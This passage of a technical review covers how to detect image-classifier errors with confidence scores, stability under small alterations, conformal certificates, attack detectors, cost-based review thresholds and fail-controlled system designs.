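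Ordinary changes to images affect current models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large image networks from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of common edit and found them generally not robust. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Shifting the image changed one small model's answers in 6.2% of trials, and rotating it changed them in 12.2%.

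A changed answer doesn't prove that the original was wrong. In the same tests, shifting the image turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. The model was right on 61.7% of the unaltered images, so it had fewer wrong answers to change, and each was about 1.4 times as likely to turn right as a right answer was to turn wrong. Instability is therefore only weak evidence of error. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) describes a way to restore a model's original answer after a change in exposure, blur or compression has altered it, which helps only if the original answer was right.

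*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also tests whether a label's probability drops when a change disrupts the content of the image. It counts the label as probably correct if the probability drops under such a change but holds up under superficial ones, and as probably wrong if the pattern is reversed. If a label stays probable after the object in the image has been destroyed, it may never have depended on that object.

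### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used the idea to detect attacked images. Many attacks rely on fine adjustments to pixel values, so a coarser copy of the image may undo them. Their "squeezers" reduce the number of colour levels or smooth neighbouring pixels, and the score compares the softmax probabilities before and after:

squeezing score = Σₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(squeezed x)|

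If squeezing lowers the probability of "malignant" from 0.9 to 0.3, the probability of "benign" rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The highest possible score is 2. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of a set of ordinary images would exceed it, a method that requires no attacked images. The threshold was much higher for CIFAR-10 (1.14) than for handwritten digits (0.0029) because squeezing often disrupts the network's output for a colour photograph but barely affects it for a digit.

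Xu and colleagues tested the detector on eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. It caught 98% of the successful attacks on digits and about 85% of those on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of the images from one of the oldest and simplest attacks, possibly because that attack makes larger changes than the squeezers can undo. An attack adapted to evade the digit detector succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels without limit, but on only 1% when it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 of the full range. They acknowledge that the method is "not immune to adversarial adaptation".

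### Label stability and confidence deviation

Feature squeezing was a defence against attackers. Kalita and Singh asked whether the same kind of comparison can find natural errors, and in particular whether it adds anything to MSP. (The section on adversarial tests covers older detectors aimed at both kinds of error, such as the one that Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich proposed in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019).)

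Kalita and Singh make six copies of each image, each with one change: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur, or JPEG compression at quality 75. These changes should not affect what the image shows. To check this, they had a vision-language model classify 360 altered photographs, and it gave every one its original class.

They compute three quantities for each image:

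- label stability S, the share of copies that keep the original label
- confidence deviation D, the average absolute change in MSP
- the consistency score C = αS + (1 − α)(1 − D), with α = 0.5

A high C means a stable prediction, so the suspicion score is s(x) = 1 − C. Here is an invented example for the scan with an MSP of 0.82.

| Copy | Label | MSP | Change in MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | malignant | 0.82 | |
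| Rotation | malignant | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Brightness | malignant | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Contrast | malignant | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Noise | malignant | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Blur | **benign** | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| JPEG | **benign** | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Four of the six copies keep the label, so S = 0.67. The changes in MSP add up to 0.44, so D = 0.07. The consistency score is 0.5 · 0.67 + 0.5 · 0.93 = 0.80, and s(x) = 0.20.

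The last row shows a flaw in the definition of D. Compression reversed the diagnosis, but the network was as confident in the new label as in the old one, so the change counts as zero. Measuring the change in the probability of "malignant" would give 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Kalita and Singh tried this and two other definitions. The best of them improved error detection slightly, but not enough to change the conclusions below.

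### What a flip requires

A label can flip only if the alteration moves the logits far enough to close the logit margin. Kalita and Singh turn this observation into an exact inequality. Let c be the predicted class, γ the logit margin of the original image, and Δ the logit displacement, which is the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. Then a flip requires

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

The proof is short. If the label flips, some rival class j now has a logit at least as high as that of c:

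z_c + Δ_c ≤ z_j + Δ_j

Before the alteration, c led every rival by at least γ, so z_c − z_j ≥ γ. Rearranging the first inequality gives

γ ≤ z_c − z_j ≤ Δ_j − Δ_c ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_c|

For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)². The sum |Δ_j| + |Δ_c| is therefore at most √2 · √(Δ_j² + Δ_c²). Since √(Δ_j² + Δ_c²) covers only two of the logits, it can't exceed ‖Δ‖, the length of the whole list. This completes the proof, which makes no assumptions about the network or the type of alteration.

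In the example, the original logits are 2.0 and 0.5, so γ is 1.5. Suppose blurring changes them to 1.0 and 1.4, which flips the label. The displacement is (−1.0, 0.9) and its length is 1.35. A flip requires √2 times the length to be more than γ, and here it is 1.90. If noise instead changes the logits to 1.6 and 0.8, the displacement has a length of 0.5, and √2 times that is only 0.71, so a displacement of that length could not have flipped the label in any direction.

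Whether a label flips therefore depends on the logits, which the network has already computed for the original image, and on the displacement. Only the displacement is new information. Take all the inputs that share the same original logits, some labelled correctly and some not. If the alterations displace the logits of both groups in the same way, stability cannot help to tell the groups apart. In symbols,

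P(right | z, S, D) = P(right | z)

and no score computed from z, S and D can have a higher AUROC than P(right | z). Kalita and Singh call this the redundancy condition. It concerns the best possible use of the original logits, which MSP may fall short of, so a consistency score could in principle beat MSP even where the condition holds. Whether it does so in practice is a matter for experiment.

### Results on clean images

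Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations, each on 1,000 images, with three random seeds per configuration. They used CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), a collection of landscape and street scenes, and OCTMNIST (retinal scans in four classes, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels). The evaluations covered four families of models and some small ensembles. "Frozen" networks keep the weights learned from ImageNet, except for a new last layer trained for the task.

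| Models | Runs | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 frozen networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

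(The figures are AUROCs for error detection. For the ensembles, the MSP is that of a single member.)

MSP outperforms the consistency score in every row. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference is 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073. The consistency score also takes 8 to 15 times as long to compute, because the network processes seven images instead of one and the program prepares the copies.

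Label stability does particularly badly on its own, perhaps partly because it can take only seven values with six copies. On the frozen convolutional networks, an alteration flipped the label about 5% of the time on average, so most images tie at the maximum of 1.

Stability also did not help detect confident errors, which MSP misses by definition. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, hardly better than guessing. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.692, below the logit margin's 0.773. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used MSP and the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

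To test the redundancy condition more directly, Kalita and Singh divided the images in each of the 84 runs on frozen convolutional networks and transformers into ten bands by logit margin. Margins within a band are similar, so any difference in stability must come from the displacement. The size of the displacement separated errors from correct predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515. Small alterations moved the logits of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and mostly flipped labels with small margins. This test holds only the margin fixed, not all the logits, but it explains the results in the table well.

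The choice of alterations also matters, and how much an alteration visibly changes an image is a poor predictor of how often it flips the label. Brightening changed CIFAR-10 images about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it flipped only 2.8% of the frozen convolutional networks' labels, compared with 21.7% for compression. On the tiny retinal scans, the 2° rotation changed no pixels, so one of the six copies was always identical to the original. Teams that adopt this criterion should therefore test each alteration on their own images. They should not simply make the alterations stronger, because raising all six to their highest tested strength lowered the consistency score's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 networks from about 0.90 to 0.755.

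*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 12 vision-language models answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. The study measured consistency by sampling ten answers to the same question, without altering the image. The probability that the model gave to its chosen option was among the best error detectors for 11 of the 12 models. For the most accurate model, this probability had an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.657 for agreement between the samples. Uncertainty on the original question also predicted which answers would change when the researchers altered the list of options. This fits the flip inequality, which makes a small margin on the original input a warning of a flip.

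### Averaging the copies

The altered copies can be more useful if a system averages their probabilities with the original's instead of counting disagreements. In the example, the classifier gives the original a 0.82 probability of "malignant" and gives the six copies 0.77, 0.83, 0.85, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.18. The average of all seven is 0.65, which is lower than the original's 0.82, so the verdict is less confident.

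On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. It was the only score based on altered copies to beat MSP there. Kalita and Singh used different alterations for averaging and for the consistency score, so the choice of alterations could explain part of the gain. In the mixed set of 13 networks, however, they measured both averaging and label agreement on mirrored and shifted copies. Averaging reached 0.865 and agreement only 0.742, though averaging only tied with MSP in that set.

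Kalita and Singh's explanation is that an average can be a better estimate of the class probabilities, whereas disagreement is a second, noisier measure of the same uncertainty. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) reports that averaging also improves prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. With altered copies, the lists were 14% shorter on average and contained the true label as often as before.

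Averaging can also reduce accuracy. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) replaced the predictions of medical image classifiers with averages over 50 altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell for 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, in the worst case from 87.0% to 55.4%. The images were 28 pixels wide, so a rotation of up to 15° changed many of their pixels, and the networks had trained on unaltered images. These results concern accuracy, not error detection. A system can avoid this loss by keeping the label from the original image and using the average only as a score, but its designers would still have to check that the score detects errors with their own images and alterations.

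### The no-flip certificate

The flip inequality also has a practical use. If an image's logit margin is larger than √2 times any displacement that the six alterations are likely to cause, its label will almost certainly survive them, and there is no need to make the copies. Kalita and Singh set the threshold by a conformal method, which relies only on how values rank in a sample:

1. Take n calibration images, which need no labels. For each one, compute R, which is √2 times the largest displacement among its six altered copies.
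2. Choose a level β, such as 0.05, and let q be the m-th smallest value of R, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, q is the 951st smallest value.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is greater than q.

The guarantee is that the chance of an image being certified and then flipping under any of the six alterations is at most β. If a certified image did flip, the inequality would make its R at least as large as its margin, which is larger than q. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 values. It therefore exceeds q, the 951st smallest calibration value, with probability at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

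| Level β | Images certified | Certified images that flipped, as a share of all images | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | under 0.01% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The guarantee held in all 84 runs at every level. The worst run at the 5% level had a flip rate of 0.3%. The share of images certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

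The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. At the 5% level, about 1 in 90 certified images were still misclassified. Accuracy on certified images is high because their logit margins are large. The certificate ranks inputs exactly as the logit margin does, but it adds a threshold that anyone can set without labelled data.

The guarantee is also looser than it may sound, because β is a share of all images. If 23.2% of images are certified, flips in 5% of all images would mean flips in more than a fifth of the certified ones, though the actual rate was far lower. The guarantee covers only these six alterations, at these strengths, on images like those used for calibration.

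### Noisy and attacked images

The redundancy condition can fail when the original input's logits are distorted. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage. Across all 19, the consistency score was again slightly behind MSP, at 0.828 against 0.835. But on the four kinds of random noise, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

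Most of the useful information came from the blurred copy. A score based on that copy alone reached 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise had probably determined the original label. The networks were also overconfident on these images, with average confidence 0.38 above their accuracy.

A system would need a way to determine when to rely on this signal. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine stability with confidence. Adding stability raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same noise, by 0.009 when it contained only clean images, and by 0.002 when it included every kind of damage except noise. Stability therefore helps mainly when a team has already encountered and labelled similar noise.

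Attacked images are the other exception. Before running this experiment, Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would beat confidence. They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to an image so that the true label becomes less likely, while keeping every pixel within a fixed limit. The table gives AUROCs for telling attacked or unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, not for finding errors.

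| Score | Attack, limit 2/255 | Attack, limit 4/255 | Attack, limit 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Feature displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

MSP's AUROC falls below 0.5 because the attack makes the network more confident in the wrong label than it usually is in a right one. A rule that flagged unusually high confidence instead would also flag the network's surest correct predictions, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping as soon as the label changed. The consistency score does much better than MSP at all three limits. It also ranks errors better in a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.32 at the smallest limit.

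Feature displacement, which measures how far the same six alterations move the feature vector, detected attacks better than the consistency score at every limit. Wani and colleagues found that a model's internal features can move a long way without changing its answer, which may be why comparing features reveals more than comparing labels. Mahalanobis distance overtook the consistency score at the largest limit. On unfamiliar images without an attack, the consistency score again did worse than MSP.

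Kalita and Singh then ran an adaptive attack, which also tried to keep the wrong label stable. With the most weight on stability, the attack reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.09 at a limit of 4/255, but it changed only 6% of labels, compared with 98% when it ignored stability. With less weight on stability, it changed 70% of labels and reduced the AUROC to 0.67, so an attacker can evade detection somewhat and still change most labels. A stronger attack might do better.

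### Stable but wrong

The results on retinal scans show that stability can be a poor guide to correctness. The frozen networks labelled only 57% to 66% of the OCTMNIST test images correctly, but their average consistency scores were between 0.93 and 0.95. Kalita and Singh measure this gap by subtracting the average consistency score from the accuracy. A frozen ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 0.629 and a consistency of 0.930 has a gap of −0.301. A large negative gap means that many labels are stable but wrong.

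The networks had learned their features from everyday photographs, but this does not fully explain the gap. Retraining the whole network on retinal scans narrowed it only to between −0.12 and −0.16, and a network trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206.

Part of the cause is a change in how common each diagnosis is. *MedMNIST v2* (2021), which introduced the dataset, took the training and test images from separate parts of an older collection. In the training images, 47.2% of the eyes are normal and only 8.0% have drusen (small deposits under the retina). In the test images, all four diagnoses are equally common. The frozen ResNet-18 had learned that drusen are rare and recognised only 12% of the drusen cases. Its wrong labels for the other drusen cases were as stable as the rest of its predictions, because slightly rotating or blurring a scan does not correct a bias against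 a diagnosis that was rare in training.

If the class frequencies in use are known, the classifier can be corrected by adding ln(frequency in use / frequency in training) to each class's logit. This adds ln(0.25/0.080) = 1.14 for drusen and ln(0.25/0.472) = −0.64 for normal eyes, which raises the drusen logit by 1.78 relative to the normal one. Over all 33 runs with convolutional networks on these scans, the correction raised the share of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53% and reduced the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. When Kalita and Singh estimated the frequencies from unlabelled test images instead, the gap shrank only to −0.224.

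They also reproduced the effect deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and testing on equal numbers of every class. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, yet its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of the alterations. The gap widened from −0.060 to −0.175, and correcting for the class frequencies narrowed it to −0.083. On the retinal scans, the other 60% or so of the gap remains unexplained.

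## Setting the threshold and acting on the flag

The scores in the last four sections rank inputs, but flagging any of them as suspicious requires a threshold. The effect of a threshold depends on the score and the classifier. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues flagged every prediction with a probability below 0.8, using several classifiers trained to spot attacks in the same records of network traffic. This rule flagged 62.1% of inputs with logistic regression and none with a decision tree, which gave every label a probability of 1 even though 12.3% of its labels were wrong. The threshold has to come from outside the classifier, either from the harm errors cause and the work reviews take, or from a maximum allowed error rate.

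### When errors have different costs

The version of Chow's rule given earlier assigns the same loss to every error, which is rarely reasonable in medicine. Suppose the loss is 100 for a missed disease, 5 for a false alarm and 2 for a review, the reviewer is always right, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

If the classifier labels a patient "healthy" with a probability of 0.97, there is a 3% chance of a missed disease. Accepting the label has an expected loss of 0.03 · 100 = 3, which is more than the loss from a review, so the system should flag it. If the label is "disease" with the same probability, the expected loss is only 0.03 · 5 = 0.15, so the system should accept it. Both predictions have an MSP of 0.97, so a threshold on MSP alone would flag both or neither.

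Let p be the probability of disease. Accepting "healthy" costs 100p and accepting "disease" costs 5(1 − p), so the rule is:

- flag "healthy" if 100p > 2, which means p > 0.02
- flag "disease" if 5(1 − p) > 2, which means p < 0.60

A "healthy" label therefore requires a probability of at least 0.98, while a "disease" label requires only 0.60. Everyone with p between 0.02 and 0.60 goes to a reviewer. The thyroid rule described at the start has the same form, sending scans with a middling probability of cancer to a radiologist.

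Using one cut-off for both labels leads to unnecessary reviews or too many missed cases of disease. With a cut-off of 0.98, the system sends a "disease" label with a probability of 0.90 for review at a cost of 2, although accepting it would have an expected cost of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.60, it accepts a "healthy" label with a probability of 0.70, at an expected cost of 30, when a review would cost 2.

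With more than two classes, the system adds up the possible losses. If c is the predicted class and C(j, c) is the cost of giving label c to an input that is really j, it should flag the input when

Σⱼ C(j, c) · pⱼ > Cᵣ

where Cᵣ is the cost of a review. It now matters which classes hold the remaining probability. A "benign cyst" label with a probability of 0.95 is safe to accept if the other 0.05 belongs to another harmless finding, but perhaps not if it belongs to a tumour.

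When no reviewer is free, the system can use the same costs to choose a label. At p = 0.10, the classifier's own label is "healthy", which has an average cost of 10, whereas "disease" has an average cost of 4.5. The two averages are equal at p = 5/105, or about 0.048. With these costs, the system should therefore label every flagged patient above that level "disease", even if the classifier's own label is "healthy".

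### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 inputs and gets 100 wrong. A rule catches 95% of the errors and flags 15% of the correct predictions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct | 1,485 | 8,415 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,580 | 8,420 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,580 flagged inputs, only 95 (6%) are misclassified. Flagging is still useful, because the error rate among unflagged inputs is 0.06%, compared with 1% across all inputs. But correct predictions outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so flagging even a modest share of them produces more false alarms than detected errors. For at least half of the flagged inputs to be errors, the rule could flag no more than about 1% of the correct predictions.

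If the classifier had made 1,000 errors instead, the same rule would flag 2,300 inputs, and the classifier would have been wrong on 41% of them. A team that improves its classifier should therefore expect a larger share of false flags, even if its detector works as well as before.

Whether 6% is too low depends on the costs of reviews and errors. At 2 per review, the 1,580 flags cost 3,160, or about 33 for each error caught. That is worth paying if every error is a missed disease, but not if every error is a false alarm. Even if this average is acceptable, the threshold may be badly placed, because the flagged inputs just above it are the least likely to be errors. A team should check whether the chance of error for those inputs, multiplied by the cost of an error, is higher than the cost of a review.

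### Certifying an error rate

Some teams can't say how much harm an error does but can set a limit, for example that no more than 5% of accepted labels may be wrong. They could take a labelled sample and choose the loosest threshold that keeps its error rate within that limit. But the sample may happen to contain unusually few errors. ShiftGuard, the framework that Gogulapati published in November 2026, allows for this with the standard Clopper-Pearson bound.

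Suppose a threshold accepts m labelled calibration images, of which k are misclassified. The bound U is the true error rate at which a sample of m images would contain k or fewer errors with a probability of only δ′:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (m choose i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = δ′

If the true rate were above U, a sample with so few errors would be even less likely. When the sample contains no errors, the formula becomes (1 − U)ᵐ = δ′. With δ′ = 0.05, a team needs 59 accepted images without an error to bring U below 5%.

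That calculation is valid for a single rule chosen in advance. Gogulapati compared 315 rules, combining five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of calibration set. If each bound had a 5% chance of being wrong, some of them probably would be, and picking the rule that looked best would favour those that looked good by chance. He therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% by 315 to get a δ′ of about 0.00016. All 315 bounds then hold together with a probability of at least 95%, so he could safely choose the rule that accepted the most images among those with a U of 5% or less. With the correction, a rule with no errors needs 171 accepted images to qualify, instead of 59. He also had to fix the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels, so he took them from a separate set of images.

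Three different error rates come out of this procedure, and they are easy to confuse. For entropy with 1,000 calibration images, they were:

- **Target risk**, 5%: the limit that Gogulapati set.
- **Certified risk**, 4.03%: the bound U, based on 15 errors among 846 accepted calibration images.
- **Observed risk**, 2.05%: the error rate on the test set, where the rule accepted 8,482 of 10,000 images and 174 of them were wrong.

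Only the certified risk supports a guarantee, because the observed risk could differ in another sample. Much of the gap between the two comes from the correction, since the same 15 errors would have given a bound of about 2.7% for a single rule chosen in advance.

### Five scores under the same certificate

The five scores were MSP, entropy, a distance, and two logistic regressions, one combining MSP and entropy and the other combining all three. The distance is from the input's feature vector to the centroid of its predicted class, after rescaling the features to vary by similar amounts. The table shows how well each score ranked errors and how many test images it could accept under the 5% target.

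| Score | AUROC | Errors in the least suspicious 5,000 | Coverage, 250 calibration images | Coverage, 500 | Coverage, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | none | none | 62.0% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding distance made the combined score worse, especially among the predictions the system would trust most. The 5,000 least suspicious images included 34 errors when ranked by the three-signal score and 8 when ranked by entropy. At 90% coverage, the counts were nearly equal, at 286 and 281. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that noise in the distance can easily reorder confident predictions because their MSPs are crowded into a narrow range (the average MSP was about 0.98). CANARY avoids that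 crowding by combining percentiles instead of raw values.

With 250 calibration images, no rule based on either score that used distance could be certified at the 5% target, so the system would have had to flag everything. To be certified, a rule had to accept at least 171 of the 250 images with no errors, or at least 220 with one. Among the 70% of test images ranked most reliable by distance, the classifier got 2.2% wrong, so a sample of 175 would contain about four errors on average.

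MSP probably passed at this size partly by luck. A coverage of 70.8% corresponds to about 177 of the 250 images, and MSP could pass only if it made no errors on them. Its error rate at that coverage was about 0.6% on the test set, so one error in 177 images would be typical, and the chance of none is roughly one in three. With another draw of 250 images, MSP might well have failed to get a certificate too. The ranking of the scores is more reliable than the exact size at which each one passes.

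These results come from one network, trained once on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The distance measure was simple, and a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance might do better. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the calibration images, and Gogulapati ran no tests on altered or unfamiliar ones. The share of scans flagged by the thyroid rule nearly tripled on a second collection, so a certificate from the first hospital may be of little use at the second.

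Even without such a change, the bound applies only to the average error rate over all accepted labels. A screening system could keep its overall error rate within 5% even if most of its errors were missed diseases. To rule that out, a team needs a separate bound on the accepted "healthy" labels, which requires more labelled cases. The no-flip certificate described earlier needs no labelled cases, but it limits only how often the classifier's labels change, not how often they are wrong.

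### A threshold for each class

Each class may need its own threshold because errors have more serious consequences in some classes than in others, and because the same score can correspond to a different likelihood of error in each class. *DEM* (2024), by Katz, Levy and colleagues, was an early attempt to address the second problem in aviation, with a monitor meant to catch attacked inputs and pass them to an expert.

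DEM makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of an input, changing each pixel by at most ε, and counts how many keep the original label. If the count exceeds a threshold T, the system accepts the label. Both ε and T depend on the predicted class. To set them, the program takes ordinary and attacked images of each class, tries 150 values of ε with every possible T, and keeps the pair with the highest value of

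0.3 · (share of ordinary images accepted) + 0.7 · (share of attacked images flagged)

The weights reflect a judgement that accepting an attacked image is worse than flagging an ordinary one. Katz and colleagues tested the method on two CIFAR-10 networks. These are some of the results for the more accurate one:

| Class | Ordinary images accepted | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% |
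| Ship | 88% | 96% |
| Airplane | 63% | 92% |
| Dog | 56% | 91% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% |

For frogs the monitor is nearly perfect, but for cats it sends about half of the ordinary images to the expert. An average over the classes would hide this difference. An older detector, trained separately for each class, accepted more of the ordinary images in most classes but flagged only 43% to 57% of the attacked ones. Katz and colleagues conclude that their results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards. Before they began, they removed every image that the networks misclassified, so the test doesn't show whether DEM can find natural errors.

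A second version of DEM uses two thresholds per class. It accepts inputs with a high count, marks those with a low count as attacks, and leaves only those in between for a person to judge. The user sets a minimum precision for each verdict, which is the share of those verdicts that are correct. Katz and colleagues set it at 85% for accepted inputs and 80% for attacks. On new images, only 27 of the 40 results reached the minimum. Such a shortfall is expected when thresholds are chosen to meet a requirement on one sample with no allowance for chance.

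The precision figures also assume that ordinary and attacked images are equally common. For cats on the more accurate network, 77% of the images marked as attacks were attacks. If only one input in 100 were an attack, the same thresholds would give a precision of about 3%. Nearly all the images the system rejected as attacks would then be ordinary, and no person would check them.

### What happens after a flag

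A flag prevents harm only if the rest of the system can do something better with the input than accept the classifier's label. Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier "fail-controlled" if it withholds its label when an input is flagged, because this turns many wrong labels into missing ones, which the surrounding system can be designed to handle. They describe nine designs.

| Design | How it works |
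|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | Uses a measure of trust built into the classifier |
| Watchdog timer | Flags an input if the classifier takes unusually long or finishes too soon |
| Input processor | Checks for damaged, attacked or unfamiliar inputs before classification |
| Output processor | Puts a threshold on the highest probability or the entropy |
| Safety wrapper | Checks the input and the output, and sometimes the steps between |
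| Recovery blocks | Tries several classifiers in turn until one gives an answer that passes its own check |
| Voting | Accepts a label only if enough classifiers agree on it |
| Weighted voting | Does the same but gives some classifiers more say |
| Stacking | Trains a further classifier on the others' answers and trust scores |

They tested all but the first two of these on three tabular and three image datasets, adding altered or previously unseen kinds of input to each test set. On the network traffic data, a random forest mislabelled 12.3% of inputs. A safety wrapper cut undetected errors to 2.5% of all inputs, but it flagged 22.3% of inputs, more than half of which the random forest had labelled correctly.

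On sensor data from a metro system, the same design removed nearly all the errors and flagged hardly any correct predictions. The test data included an oil leak, a kind of failure absent from the training data, and the input check detected every case. A system designer can't count on unfamiliar inputs being so easy to detect.

On both tabular data and images, voting left the fewest undetected errors. Its benefit depends on the classifiers making different mistakes. Khokhar and colleagues measured how often two designs both gave the same input a wrong label without flagging it. Two designs built on different image networks had undetected error rates of 5.1% and 5.6%, and they shared undetected errors on about 4% of images. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been well under 1%. Because the two shared most of their undetected errors, a second network trained on the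 same images may be a poor fallback.

Recovery blocks have a different weakness, in that they flag nothing if the last classifier always answers. They work best when the strictest classifiers come first and the ones that rarely flag come last. With tabular data, a version of this design flagged between 48% and 98% of the unseen kinds of input, but it flagged none of them when Khokhar and colleagues ended the sequence with a decision tree that always answered. The tree removed the need for a fallback outside the software, but only by labelling the inputs that every earlier classifier had declined.

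Stacking also flagged none of these inputs, but with a better outcome. The tasks had only two labels, normal and anomalous, and the final classifier learned that an input flagged by the ensemble's members was probably anomalous. This made it almost perfectly accurate on the metro data. With more than two classes, a flag does not indicate a particular label, so stacking loses this advantage.

The surrounding system's options depend on where it operates. A car that can't identify a traffic sign may consult its map data, hand control to the driver or brake, provided the flag comes early enough. Railway systems already treat a component as faulty if it produces no output for several cycles in a row, so repeated flags can bring a train to a safe stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it has to keep flying without the label.

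Each of these responses reduces availability, the share of time the system can do its job. If a train stopped after three consecutive flags and its classifier flagged 22.3% of inputs at random, about one in 90 groups of three consecutive inputs would stop it. Real flags tend to cluster, in fog or when a sensor is dirty, so the stops would probably be longer and more frequent. To justify a threshold, the designer therefore has to know how many interruptions the service can tolerate, as well as how much the threshold lowers the error rate among accepted labels.

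### When the fallback is a person

The simplest plan is to send flagged inputs to an expert, and the cost rule above assumes that the expert is always right. In the example with 10,000 inputs, 5 errors escape the rule and a person decides the 1,580 flagged cases. If that person mislabels 1% of them, about 21 errors remain in total, compared with 100 without review. At 5%, 84 remain, and at 6%, about 100 remain, so the review achieves nothing. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer's error rate on flagged inputs is lower than the classifier's. False flags lower the classifier's error rate on flagged inputs, so a rule that raises more of them needs more accurate reviewers.

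Imperfect review also changes which labels to flag. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of diseases and wrongly finds disease in 10% of healthy patients. With the earlier costs, reviewing a patient with a probability p of disease now costs

2 + 0.1 · 100p + 0.1 · 5(1 − p) = 2.5 + 9.5p

It is then better to accept every "disease" label without review, because the reviewer might overturn a correct one and miss the disease. "Healthy" labels still need checking, but with a cut-off of about 0.972 instead of 0.98.

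A team should measure the reviewers' error rate on flagged inputs rather than ordinary ones. A scan that is ambiguous to the classifier may be hard for a radiologist too, and a reviewer who finds 94 of every 100 flagged labels correct may begin to approve them out of habit. The experiments above did not measure reviewers' errors. Katz and colleagues intend DEM's flags for a human expert but tested the method without one. Gogulapati stopped measuring once the system had declined to answer, as did Khokhar and colleagues.

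### Safety requirements and aviation rules

In safety engineering, the acceptable error rate normally comes from an analysis of the whole system. In *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli analyzed a classifier that detects attacks on a car's internal network. They identified the hazards, rated their severity under the automotive standard ISO 26262, and arrived at an acceptable risk of 0.01. They treat missed attacks as the direct danger and false alarms mainly as a loss of availability, so the limit applies to missed attacks. They noted that the main safety standards did not yet cover machine learning, and that most set limits for a function of the whole system. A designer therefore must decide how much of the permitted risk to allocate to the classifier, which depends on the fallback available when it fails.

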